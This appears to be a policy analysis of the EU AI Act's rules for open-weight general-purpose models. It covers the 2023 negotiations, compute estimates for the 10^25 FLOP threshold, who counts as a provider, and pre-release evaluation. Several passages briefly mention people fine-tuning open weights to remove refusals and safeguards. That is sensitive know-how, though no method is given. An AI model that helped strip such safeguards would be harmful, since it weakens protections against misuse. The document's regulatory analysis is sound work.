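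The final text requires a free and open-source licence, as the first version did, and the licence must grant the four rights listed in the second. It lifts fewer duties than either version would have. The second, for instance, would also have lifted the duty to cooperate with the authorities, because that duty was in the same article.

No published document records why negotiators attached the exception. One likely reason is that, without it, a company with a model above the threshold could have avoided the upper tier's systemic-risk testing by publishing the weights under an open licence, while a competitor with an equally capable closed model would still have had to test. Parliament, which had wanted to regulate every foundation model, had little reason to accept that.

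The Commission's draft also suggests a concern about publication itself. Its recital on systemic risk lists "release and distribution strategies" and "the potential to remove guardrails" among the factors that influence such risks. Both are relevant to published weights. But the recital doesn't single out open models, and the draft's duties are the same for open and closed ones.

### What each side gained in December 2023

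The final session ran from 6 to 8 December. In the first part, negotiators reached a provisional agreement on general-purpose models, according to a Euractiv report that Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) reproduced on 7 December. The three institutions announced a deal on the whole Act late on 8 December.

Parliament secured binding duties for models, backed by fines, and kept the public summary of training content. In return, it gave up its demand that all the duties apply to every foundation model. Model evaluation, which the November draft had required of everyone, was now required only in the upper tier, along with adversarial testing.

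France, Germany and Italy lost on the main question, since the Act regulates models and does so in two tiers. They did get a much lighter lower tier than Parliament had wanted, and providers could use codes of practice to show compliance. The compute threshold went against France, falling from 10^26 FLOP in the Spanish draft to 10^25, which brings in models trained with a tenth of the computation. In early 2024, according to Open Future, France still considered the threshold too low and the copyright transparency rule too broad. It dropped its objections just before the governments' ambassadors approved the text on 2 February. IMRO's *AI Act definitive text endorsed by EU member states* reported that France attached conditions about trade secrets and excessive burdens.

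The Commission got the two tiers it had suggested in October and the job of enforcing them. The two-tier approach must already have been under discussion when the three governments wrote their November paper, because they opposed it there. The International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* reverses this order, presenting the tiered system as the Commission's response to that paper and to Parliament's demand for binding rules.

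The deal gave open-source developers the tiers that six of their main organisations had requested in July. It also exempted open models in the lower tier from documentation requirements, which went beyond the request. Open Future, one of the six, thought the exemption was a mistake. In Open Future's *A Frankenstein-like approach* (2023), published on 14 December, Keller argued that the tiers alone would have left open developers enough room. He argued that the exemption allowed open models to be less well documented than closed ones and gave companies that wanted to avoid basic transparency a reason to use an open licence while ignoring its spirit. He proposed keeping the exemption for AI systems and dropping it for general-purpose models.

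Keller was right that a competent project could write this documentation fairly easily. But his worry about abuse seems overstated, because a company has to give away its model under a genuinely open licence to avoid some paperwork, and it must still publish information on architecture and usage. Negotiators kept both the exemption and the exception for systemic risk. Keller's article did not oppose that exception.

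In the forum discussion *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU's new AI rules*, Jordan Maris of the Open Source Initiative later wrote that he "was responsible for creating" the exemption when he worked for the EU. This may well be true, but the published drafts don't name their authors, and Maris didn't say which institution he had worked for or which version of the exemption he meant.

Parliament approved the final text on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council adopted it unanimously that May.

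### The Microsoft deal

On 26 February 2024, between the ambassadors' approval and Parliament's vote, Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral. Microsoft would offer Mistral's models through its cloud service Azure and invest €15 million in the company. The same day, Mistral released Mistral Large, its most capable model so far, without publishing the weights.

The announcement angered several people who had worked on the Act. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of Parliament, said that European regulators had been played. The critics believed Mistral had argued for lighter rules as an independent European champion of open models while preparing an alliance with one of the largest American technology companies. Mistral replied that it remained independent and would keep publishing open models. The Commission said it would examine the agreement.

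Deals like this usually take time to negotiate, so Mistral may well have been talking to Microsoft during the trilogue. If so, its public argument would look less than candid. That wouldn't show that Microsoft directed Mistral's lobbying, and nothing in the negotiating documents suggests it did.

The affair came too late to influence the Act's terms, which negotiators had settled in December. It also had little bearing on the open-source exemption, because a closed model such as Mistral Large could never have qualified.

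## When does an open-weight model count as posing systemic risk?

According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model is classified as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission designates it as having equivalent capabilities or impact. The Act doesn't name any tests for high-impact capabilities, so in practice the first route depends mostly on the presumption that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them.

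Neither route depends on the licence or on whether the developer publishes the weights. Published weights make part of the calculation easier to check, since anyone can count the parameters. But the weights don't show how much text the developer used for training.

### How to estimate training compute

Language models process text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. A standard estimate of the computation needed to train one is

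**C ≈ 6 × N × D**

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. When the model predicts the next token, each active parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic, so 4 more.

Active parameters are those a model uses for a given token. A dense model uses all of its parameters for every token. A sparse model, also called a mixture of experts, divides most of its parameters into groups and sends each token through only a few groups. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token.

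The European Commission's Guidelines give this formula with *total* parameters, but only for dense models. Using all 671 billion of DeepSeek-V3's parameters would give 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, far above the threshold. The Guidelines' more general method multiplies the number of passes during training by the operations in each pass. Idle parameters add no operations, so the calculation for sparse models should use active parameters.

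Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model, on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is almost four times the threshold. DeepSeek trained its model on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a third of the threshold. The table applies the formula to these and some other open-weight models, using parameter and token counts from their developers.

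| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Against 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Above |
| Mistral Large 2 (2024) | 123 billion | Unknown | Unknown | Above if over 13.6 trillion tokens |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | Below |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta, 2025) | 17 billion | About 22 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 | Below, with a doubt about distillation |
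| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI, 2026) | 32 billion | About 30.5 trillion | 5.9 × 10^24 | Below |
| GLM-5 (Z.ai, 2026) | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 | Below |
| Mistral Large 4 | 49 billion | Unknown | Unknown | Above if over 34 trillion tokens |

Mistral Large 4 would need about 34 trillion training tokens to cross the compute threshold, somewhat more than Z.ai used for GLM-5. Mistral doesn't usually publish token counts, and the model could plausibly be on either side. The Hugging Face guide *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* lists Mistral Large 2 as above the threshold, along with the closed models GPT-4o and Grok 4. The guide gives no calculation, but the classification seems likely to be right for a dense model of that size. Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large 2 both came out before August 2025, so their providers have until August 2027 to comply.

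A developer can also estimate compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the running time in seconds, each chip's peak speed and the average share of that speed the chips achieved. In one example, the Commission assumes that an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, runs at half its peak of 989 trillion operations per second. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 23 days.

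### What else goes into the total

The figures in the table cover only pre-training, so they are minimum estimates. The presumption depends on *cumulative* compute, which includes synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, according to the European Commission's *Recital 111* page. For the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, which helps determine whether a model is general-purpose, the Commission counts only computation that directly updates the parameters.

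Synthetic data is text or other material that a model generates for training. If the data isn't public, the provider must count the compute used to generate it, including compute for data it threw away. For example, a provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100. If the provider starts from existing weights or merges several models, it must also count the compute used to produce those weights. Low-precision operations count in full, even though they make training cheaper.

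The European Commission lets providers leave out:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible,
- testing the model, including adversarial testing,
- research and failed experiments that only taught the developers something,
- training a larger "parent" model whose behaviour the new model learns to imitate, a technique called distillation,
- training auxiliary models, such as those that score the new model's answers, and
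- repeating calculations to save memory.

Excluding tests from the compute count is sensible, because a provider just below the threshold might otherwise avoid testing to stay below it. The exclusion for public synthetic data slightly favours developers who publish their training data.

Post-training could push some sparse models over the 10^25 FLOP threshold. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks and the developer trains it to repeat what worked. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per active parameter, and training on it takes another 6. To bring GLM-5 up to the threshold, Z.ai would have had to generate and train on roughly 10 trillion tokens during reinforcement learning. That is about a third of the number it used in pre-training, and far more than developers used for post-training a few years ago. But developers now use much more compute for post-training,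 so pre-training figures alone can no longer show whether a model near the threshold has crossed it.

Compute used for distillation is harder to classify. Meta trained Llama 4 Maverick partly to imitate Llama 4 Behemoth, a model with 288 billion active parameters that it never released. The Commission excludes the compute used to train Behemoth, but not clearly the compute used to run it to produce material for Maverick to imitate. Running Behemoth once over Maverick's 22 trillion training tokens would take about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to exceed the threshold without any other training. Meta said it got most of this material from Behemoth's own training run, so the exclusion may well cover the compute that produced it, although the Guidelines don't address compute that serves both purposes.

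The provider's estimate must be accurate, in its own best judgement, to within 30% of the figure it reports. A provider that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP could have used 1.04 × 10^25 and still be within the allowed margin. It must document its method and assumptions, so the AI Office could still examine how it arrived at a figure below the 10^25 threshold.

### Notification can come before training ends

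According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the requirement or "it becomes known that it will be met". The Commission expects providers to estimate their total compute before the large pre-training run begins, because they have to plan the run and reserve chips anyway. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the two weeks start then.

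A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep monitoring its compute use throughout the model's life, because its own later training counts towards the same total. Moonshot AI, for example, trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens and then trained it on about 15 trillion more to produce Kimi K2.5, roughly doubling the compute.

The notification must give the compute estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explain how the provider calculated it. The provider doesn't need to wait for approval, but the notification gives the AI Office a chance to engage with the provider before release.

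*Recital 112*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says early notice is especially important for planned open-source releases because the measures needed for compliance "may be more difficult to implement" after release.

The Commission can fine a provider that fails to notify it, and can designate the model as posing systemic risk without a notification. The systemic-risk duties then apply from when the model met the condition, even if the Commission found out later.

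### How a provider can rebut the presumption

With its notification, a provider can argue that its model's specific characteristics make it an exception that does not present systemic risks. The provider bears the burden of proof.

A provider's most promising argument against the presumption is that the model doesn't have high-impact capabilities despite the compute used to train it. The provider has to supply actual or forecast benchmark results, and the European Commission strongly advises adding details such as the architecture, the training data and techniques, and the tools the model will use. The arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. A provider could probably meet this standard if the training run failed, or if the model was trained with a great deal of compute on a narrow range of data and is mediocre at most tasks.

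The argument also gets easier to make as other models improve, because the Commission considers how the model compares with the most advanced ones at the time of notification, as well as how far it exceeds the threshold. The provider of a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP has a better case if the leading models used fifty times as much compute than if they used twice as much.

A provider can also concede that its model has high-impact capabilities but argue that it poses no systemic risk. The Commission does not accept existing or planned mitigations as grounds for this argument. For example, a developer might train its model to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks and filter dangerous material out of the training data. These measures may help it comply with Article 55, but they don't remove the model from the systemic-risk class. Otherwise, a provider could avoid the duty to assess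 its safeguards by asserting that they worked.

This rule makes particular sense for open-weight models, because anyone who has the weights can try to train the refusals away. It also prevents a closed provider from relying on the filters on its servers. The rule is harder to apply to filtered training data. If filtering kept the model from learning a dangerous skill, the provider could describe the filtering as a mitigation or as the reason the capability is missing. The Guidelines don't specify which description applies, but a model with such a gap would probably still match the most advanced models in other respects.

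Submitting arguments doesn't suspend the duties, and Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision, give it access to the file and let it respond. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially or turn out to have been seriously incomplete or wrong.

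### Capable models below the threshold

DeepSeek-V3 is a good test of the threshold because its pre-training used less than a tenth of the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, but DeepSeek claimed similar or better results on most benchmarks in its technical report. The two models scored almost the same on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and DeepSeek-V3 got 59.1% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, against 51.1% for Llama. A developer's own comparisons deserve some caution, but the gap in compute is so large that the threshold is still a poor measure of the difference in ability.

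Article 51 could still cover a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, because the legal test is whether a model has high-impact capabilities, which is possible at any level of compute. But the official benchmarks for showing this did not yet exist when the Commission wrote its Guidelines in July 2025. Until it adopts some, the Commission recognises only two triggers for notification: crossing 10^25 FLOP, and modifying another provider's systemic-risk model using more than a third of its original compute. A provider below the compute threshold therefore has little reason to classify its own model as systemic-risk.

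Matching an older frontier model is also not enough to pose systemic risk under the Act's definition. When DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, it was roughly comparable to GPT-4o, but OpenAI had already released o1, a stronger reasoning model. A defender of the threshold could therefore argue that V3 was not among the most advanced models.

This defence is legally sound but less convincing as safety policy. If a closed model could give dangerous help with a cyberattack one year, an equally capable open-weight model could do so the next, without the provider's filters and account checks. By then it might not be among the most advanced models, and defenders may have improved, but the existence of a stronger model doesn't make the older ability harmless.

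Hacker and colleagues argue that the threshold may miss smaller systems built deeply into critical infrastructure, while catching models that take a lot of computation but play little part in society. They also cite earlier work arguing that advances in reinforcement learning and efficiency had undermined the threshold before the rules were in place. Their objection about little-used models is weaker for open weights, because a provider can't know at publication how widely people will use its model and can't limit that use afterwards.

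### Designation by the Commission

The Commission can designate a model below the threshold on its own initiative, or after a formal alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office. It must consider seven criteria, which appear in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII*:

1. The number of parameters.
2. The quality or size of the training data.
3. The compute used for training, or related measures such as cost, time and energy.
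4. The kinds of input and output, including special ones such as biological sequences.
5. Benchmark results and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use.
6. Its reach in the internal market.
7. The number of registered end users.

The Commission presumes that a model's reach gives it a high impact if its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. Meeting that threshold only helps establish one criterion and doesn't by itself put a model in the upper tier, although it would have under the Spanish presidency's draft.

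The criteria based on registered users suit closed models much better than open ones. A company that sells access through its own servers knows how many customers it has, but someone who downloads weights from a public repository may never register with the developer, and anyone can pass on copies. A model that 50,000 European firms run on their own machines could have no registered business users. The Commission couldn't then use the presumption based on registered business users, though it could still consider downloads or surveys as evidence of the model's reach.

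Capability evidence is more useful for open-weight models, because the AI Office or an independent researcher can download and test them. The European Commission says in its answers to questions about AI agents that a model's autonomy and use of tools "can be decisive" in designation. Both depend partly on the software other people build around the model, so an open-weight model could come to qualify after its release.

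The duties begin when the Commission informs the provider of the designation. For an open-weight model, that could be months after the weights are published, when some of the most useful safeguards are no longer possible. Six months after the designation, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new and detailed reasons. Article 52 doesn't give this right to providers whose models are classified as posing systemic risk because of their compute.

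### Scientific models outside the definition

Designation is also limited to general-purpose models. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) argues that this limit leaves out powerful biological models.

ESM3 is a family of models for designing proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's amino acid sequence, three-dimensional shape or biological function, and the model predicts the missing parts. The developer, EvolutionaryScale, has published the weights of the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters. It offers versions with 7 and 98 billion parameters only through its own servers, with safety filters.

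Qureshi and colleagues assessed the danger by dividing a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. They judged that ESM3 could make four of these easier: design, learning from tests, building and weaponisation. An attacker has to complete every step, so small improvements multiply. If better tools raised the chance of success at each of four steps from 50% to 60%, the chance of completing all seven would roughly double.

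Qureshi and colleagues base this judgement on reasoning rather than an experiment, and they call their assessments subjective. They also cite other researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much to real-world risk. An attacker would still need a laboratory and the skill to use it. The paper makes a plausible case for requiring a risk assessment, but it doesn't show that ESM3 has made attacks easier.

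The Act is ambiguous about whether ESM3 counts as a general-purpose model. Under Recital 98, models with at least a billion parameters that learn from a large amount of data should count as general, and ESM3 arguably performs several distinct tasks, although all concern proteins. But the Commission's indicative test requires a model to generate language, or images or video from text, and the Guidelines list a model trained specifically on "physical systems" as outside the definition. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3.

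They seem to have made a mistake about compute. They give 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP for the open version, which would be ten times the general-purpose threshold. But applying the formula to their own figures of 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens gives about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP. EvolutionaryScale would have had to repeat the data about 165 times to reach the higher number, which more likely belongs to the 98-billion-parameter version. If so, the open version fails both parts of the Commission's test. This supports the conclusion that ESM3 falls outside the rules, but it also means that dropping the language requirement wouldn't make the rules apply to the open version.

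Qureshi and colleagues also point out that Annex XIII mentions biological sequences, which suggests that legislators had biological risks in mind. However, the annex only helps the Commission choose among general-purpose models, and the mention could refer to a language model that also handles DNA. The Commission could reinterpret "general-purpose" without new legislation, because it wrote the indicative test, which allows exceptions. A provider could then ask the Court of Justice whether the new reading fits the Act.

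### Changing the threshold

The European Commission can change the 10^25 threshold or add benchmarks through a delegated act, a type of secondary law that Parliament or the Council can block. Under Recital 111, the threshold should be adjusted for better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because developers can reach the same ability with less compute. But more efficient hardware makes computation cheaper and lets everyone train larger models, so more models exceed the threshold without being among the most advanced, which is a reason to raise it.

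Changing only the compute threshold would replace one kind of error with another. Raising it to 10^26 FLOP, the figure in the Spanish draft, would exclude Llama 3.1 405B and still miss efficient sparse models. Lowering it to 3 × 10^24 would cover DeepSeek-V3, but also dense 70-billion-parameter models trained on 15 trillion tokens, several of which have never been close to the frontier.

Benchmarks measure ability more directly than compute does, and outsiders can repeat them on published weights. Before training, however, a provider can calculate compute fairly well but can only forecast benchmark results. Compute is therefore the better trigger for early notification, and benchmarks would be most useful for catching capable models that fall below the compute threshold. Recital 111 recommends using both. It also allows thresholds to reflect how a provider will place its model on the market,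 which seems to allow a separate threshold for open-weight models.

The European Commission mentioned in an early Q&A that its in-house scientific service, the Joint Research Centre, had a research project on what should count as a general-purpose model. The centre also assembled a pool of experts to advise the AI Office on how to classify general-purpose and systemic-risk models, and the Commission took their input into account in the Guidelines. Hacker and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the compute threshold was "already under scrutiny for revision", but the Commission does not appear to have formally proposed a new figure.

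### The missing list

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and other confidential information. It sets no date for the first list. By autumn 2026 the Commission did not appear to have published one or announced any designation, though it may have received notifications that it has not made public. It also did not publicly identify the recipients of its first formal information requests that August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

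The missing list also affects companies that want to modify an open-weight model, because their own duties depend on whether the model is classed as posing systemic risk. Without a list, they have to ask the provider or make their own estimate. For a model like Mistral Large 4, that estimate requires a token count they may not be able to get.

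## Who is responsible once the weights are on a public repository?

The provider of an open-weight model is the developer that publishes it. In one of the European Commission's examples, a company develops a model and uploads it to a repository run by another company, and the first company is the provider. A host such as Hugging Face isn't a provider, because it neither develops the model nor offers it under its own name. The Act's duties for importers and distributors apply only to AI systems, so a host has no obligations under Chapter V.

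If a company pays a contractor to develop a model and then publishes the model, the company is the provider. When many people develop a model together, the Commission usually treats the coordinator as the provider, though it may choose the group itself. For example, Hugging Face coordinated BigScience, a collaboration of more than a thousand researchers that published the language model BLOOM in 2022, so Hugging Face may well be BLOOM's provider as well as its host.

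Only a model's first release in the EU counts as placing it on the market, so someone who later uploads an unchanged copy to another site does not become its provider. The original developer remains the provider, even of copies it doesn't know about.

### When a free download is commercial

The Act covers only models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", but a company that gives its weights away can still be acting commercially, for example if it wants developers to get used to its tools or to buy its hosted version.

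For borderline cases the Commission refers to its Blue Guide, a handbook on EU product rules. The guide interprets commercial activity as supply in a business-related context, and considers how regularly and with what intentions someone supplies products. Non-profit organisations can meet this test, but hobbyists who supply products only occasionally normally don't. A research institute that regularly publishes models for companies to use is probably a provider, while a student who uploads one model probably isn't.

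The commercial-activity test is separate from the open-source exemption's ban on monetisation. A company that earns nothing from a model can keep the exemption and still be publishing the model in the course of a commercial activity. The commercial-activity test will rarely matter for systemic-risk models, since hobbyists can't afford 10^25 FLOP of training compute.

### Developers outside the EU

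A developer in Hangzhou or California that places its model on the EU market has the same duties as one in Paris, even if it has no office or paying customers in the EU. The European Commission counts the first upload to a public repository "for direct download on the Union market" as placement, and people in the EU can normally download from the large repositories.

A model can also reach the EU inside another company's product. For example, a Californian developer might supply a model to a firm in Singapore, which builds it into an app and sells the app in Spain. The Commission would then treat the model as placed on the EU market and the Californian developer as its provider.

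The developer can avoid this by excluding distribution and use of the model in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". The exclusion must also cover products intended for the EU market. If the firm in Singapore sells its app in Spain anyway, it becomes the provider of both the model and the app.

The firm would then have to publish a summary of training content it may never have seen. If the model posed systemic risk, the firm would also have to meet the Article 55 duties while knowing little about how the model was trained. It might be breaching the developer's licence too.

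The rule fits private supply better than open repositories. The Commission wrote it for models that a developer first supplies outside the EU and did not explain whether a sentence in a licence is enough when anyone in Spain can download the file. A developer that also blocked downloads from the EU would have a stronger case.

### Meta's EU clause

Meta has denied users based in the EU rights to its multimodal Llama models, which process images as well as text. The use policy on Meta's *Llama 3.2 11B Vision* page, dated September 2024, withholds the licence from anyone who is "an individual domiciled in, or a company with a principal place of business in" the EU. The next sentence exempts end users of products that contain the models. Meta repeated both sentences in its policy for Llama 4.

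This clause doesn't seem to meet the Commission's test, because it excludes European developers rather than the European market. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* confirms that a firm based outside the EU may distribute products containing these models inside it, and may even have its developers in an EU office do the work. So if an American company sells an app in France that is built on Llama 4, Meta is still the model's provider under the Commission's reading.

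In July 2024, Meta announced that it would not release its next multimodal model in the EU "due to the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Meta did not name a law, but Axios' *Scoop* (2024) attributed the decision to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) rather than the AI Act. Meta wanted to train models on public Facebook and Instagram posts, and in June it had received an order to pause training on Europeans' data.

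A month later, the heads of Meta and Spotify made a similar complaint in *Mark Zuckerberg and Daniel Ek on Why Europe Should Embrace Open-Source AI* (2024), blaming "incoherent and complex regulation". According to DIGIT, they objected to delays in using data that companies routinely use elsewhere. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* records that Llama 4's training data later included public posts from both platforms.

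The AI Act was probably not a main reason for the clause, though "regulatory environment" is vague enough to include it. The Act doesn't treat multimodal models more strictly than text-only ones, and Meta released the text-only Llama 3.1 405B in the EU that same July, although it was far above the systemic-risk threshold. However, Meta planned to launch the multimodal model in the United Kingdom, which had almost the same data protection law but no AI Act. According to Axios, Meta explained this by saying that EU regulators took much longer to interpret existing law.

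A Commission spokesperson replied that companies were responsible for making their services comply with EU law, including the coming AI Act, according to Engadget's *Meta will withhold multimodal AI models from the EU amid regulatory uncertainty*.

Meta has since released Muse Glimmer, a multimodal model with 30 billion parameters, under a different licence, Apache 2.0 (Hugging Face, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer*, 2026). That licence has no territorial limits, so Meta is the model's provider in the EU.

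### When a modifier becomes a provider

The Act doesn't specify when someone who trains downloaded weights further becomes the provider of the modified model. Under the European Commission's test, the modification must significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats the use of more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change.

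For Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. By the usual formula, a modifier who updates all the parameters would reach this after training on 5.2 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (5.2 × 10^12) ≈ 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP

A company that wants the model to answer questions in its own style might fine-tune it on ten million tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^6) ≈ 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP

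The fine-tune uses about 1/520,000 of the threshold compute. On H100 chips running at half their peak speed, it takes about 14 chip-hours, compared with roughly 7 million for the larger modification. The threshold for this model is also higher than 10^25 FLOP, so only modifiers who could have trained a systemic-risk model from scratch cross it.

Some realistic modifications use more than a third of the original compute. Meta reports using about 1.8 million H100 hours to build the 90-billion-parameter vision version of Llama 3.2 from an existing text model. The table shows what would happen if someone other than the original developer had done such work.

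| Modification | Estimated compute | Share of original | Would the modifier become a provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on 10 million tokens | 2.4 × 10^19 | 0.00006% | No |
| Adding vision to Llama 3.1 70B, with Meta's chip-hours at half speed | 3.2 × 10^24 | About 50% | Yes |
| Training Kimi K2 on 15 trillion more tokens | 2.9 × 10^24 | About 97% | Yes |
| Training Llama 3.1 405B on 6 trillion more tokens | 1.5 × 10^25 | About 38% | Yes, of a systemic-risk model |

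A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only the modification and the new data, and its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only those too. If the original model posed systemic risk, the European Commission presumes that the modified model does too, so the modifier must notify the Commission and meet the Article 55 duties.

If a modifier can't find out or estimate the original compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it isn't. For Mistral Large 4, whose token count and classification are unknown, a modifier could train on about 11 trillion more tokens before reaching the first threshold, or about 110 billion before reaching the second.

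### What the one-third rule misses

Compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model's safety. Teaching a model a new language might take trillions of tokens and barely change how dangerous it is. Training it to stop refusing dangerous requests takes far less data, and whoever does it can publish the result without becoming a provider. Meta's policy forbids removing Llama 3.2's safety measures, so Meta could sue a modifier who does this, but the policy gives the AI Office no power over them.

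The European Commission's underlying test mentions significant changes in systemic risk, so the Commission could in theory treat a modifier who causes such a change as a provider. But its *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original model's training compute. A modifier who uses less could reasonably rely on this.

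Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg proposed a different test in *The Regulation of Fine-Tuning* (2025), which combines a compute threshold with an assessment of whether the modification creates or increases risks. The test would cover the removal of safeguards, but every modifier would have to assess its changes to find out whether it was a provider.

The rule also leaves a gap when a modification pushes a model over the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and someone else modifies it using another 2.5 × 10^24. The total of 1.05 × 10^25 would normally raise the presumption of systemic risk. But the modifier used less than a third of the original compute, so it isn't a provider, and the original developer did not do the extra training, so apparently neither has to notify the Commission.

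The European Commission defends the rule partly on the grounds that the original provider should consider foreseeable modifications in its own risk assessment. In the Commission's view, the provider can no longer reasonably foresee how the risk will change once a modification exceeds the one-third threshold, so the modifier should take over responsibility. The Commission also expects modifications of that size to involve enough new data to justify the copyright duties.

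The Commission chose a relative threshold because training on the same data takes more compute for a larger model. According to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, the spring 2025 draft instead set a fixed threshold of about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. A modifier of Llama 3.1 405B would have become a provider after training on about 1.2 billion tokens, while a modifier of a one-billion-parameter model would have needed 500 billion. The relative threshold applies the same proportion to both models. Even the draft threshold was more than a hundred times the compute needed for the ten-million-token fine-tune.

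The Commission also wanted to spare ordinary businesses. When it presented the Guidelines, a spokesperson said many companies in the EU don't develop their own general-purpose models, The Stack reported. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently meet the criterion, which it calls "primarily forward-looking", and says it may change its approach.

This defence is convincing for most fine-tunes. A company that adapts a model to its customer-service records has no use for a systemic-risk assessment, and the AI Office could hardly supervise every such company. Someone who removes safeguards for criminal purposes would ignore the duties anyway. The rule is hardest to defend for people who openly publish altered versions of the most capable models, since they could do a basic risk assessment and there are few such models. It would be sensible to add a test based on effects, limited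 to systemic-risk models.

### Copies of models from before August 2025

Providers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Downloading or re-uploading such a model doesn't change that deadline, because neither places it on the market for the first time. Meta remains the provider of every unchanged copy of Llama 3.1 405B, and people who hold those copies don't have to delete or update them.

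The later deadline covers an old model for its whole life, and the European Commission reads that to include further development by the same provider. Moonshot AI published Kimi K2 in July 2025 and Kimi K2.5, a further-trained version of K2, in January 2026. On a literal reading, K2.5 is the same model, so Moonshot also has until August 2027 to comply for it. The Commission might respond that training on another 15 trillion tokens amounts to a new pre-training run. If another company had done the same training, it would have been the provider of a new model, with duties from the day of release.

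It is less clear what happens when a provider withdraws an old model before the deadline. Meta no longer offers Llama 3.1 70B on its download page and recommends Llama 3.3 70B instead, but other people still have the files. The Commission counts use as part of a model's life, so deleting the official upload probably doesn't end the provider's duties. For a model of that size, these duties are mostly documentation, which Meta can still write. The provider of an old systemic-risk model would also have to assess and reduce the risks of copies it can't change.

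## What must a provider evaluate before publishing the weights?

*Article 55* of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to evaluate it, test it adversarially, and assess and reduce its risks, but doesn't specify when. According to the European Commission's page for *Recital 114*, which is part of the Act's preamble, providers should perform the necessary evaluations of a model "in particular prior to its first placing on the market". Recitals aren't binding, so a developer could in theory argue that it may publish a model first and evaluate it later. That argument would be weak, especially for an open-weight model, because Article 55 covers risks that stem from placing the model on the market.

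The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires its signatories to complete a full risk assessment before placing a model on the market, which for an open-weight model normally means before the first upload. Samwald, Bengio and other independent experts drafted the Code's Safety and Security chapter. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test their most advanced models.

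### The Framework

The provider first needs a Framework, its standing document on how it assesses, accepts and reduces systemic risk. The Framework sets out the levels of risk the provider recognises and the safeguards it would need at each. It also estimates when the provider will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached so far. The provider must approve the Framework internally at least two weeks before releasing the model. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has published a sample Framework based on the Code, and companies can copy the sample freely (METR, 2025).

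The Framework must also describe who is responsible for managing the risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities: overseeing the process, managing the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and giving assurance that it is adequate. The Code presumes that a provider has divided these properly if, among other things, the executive responsible for risk assessments doesn't also run research or product development. The person in charge of assessing a model therefore shouldn't be someone whose main job is to get it published.

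During training, the provider runs quick tests at points it has chosen in advance, such as after a certain amount of compute. Before release, it carries out the full process of identifying the risks, analysing them and deciding whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the process.

### Identifying and analysing the risks

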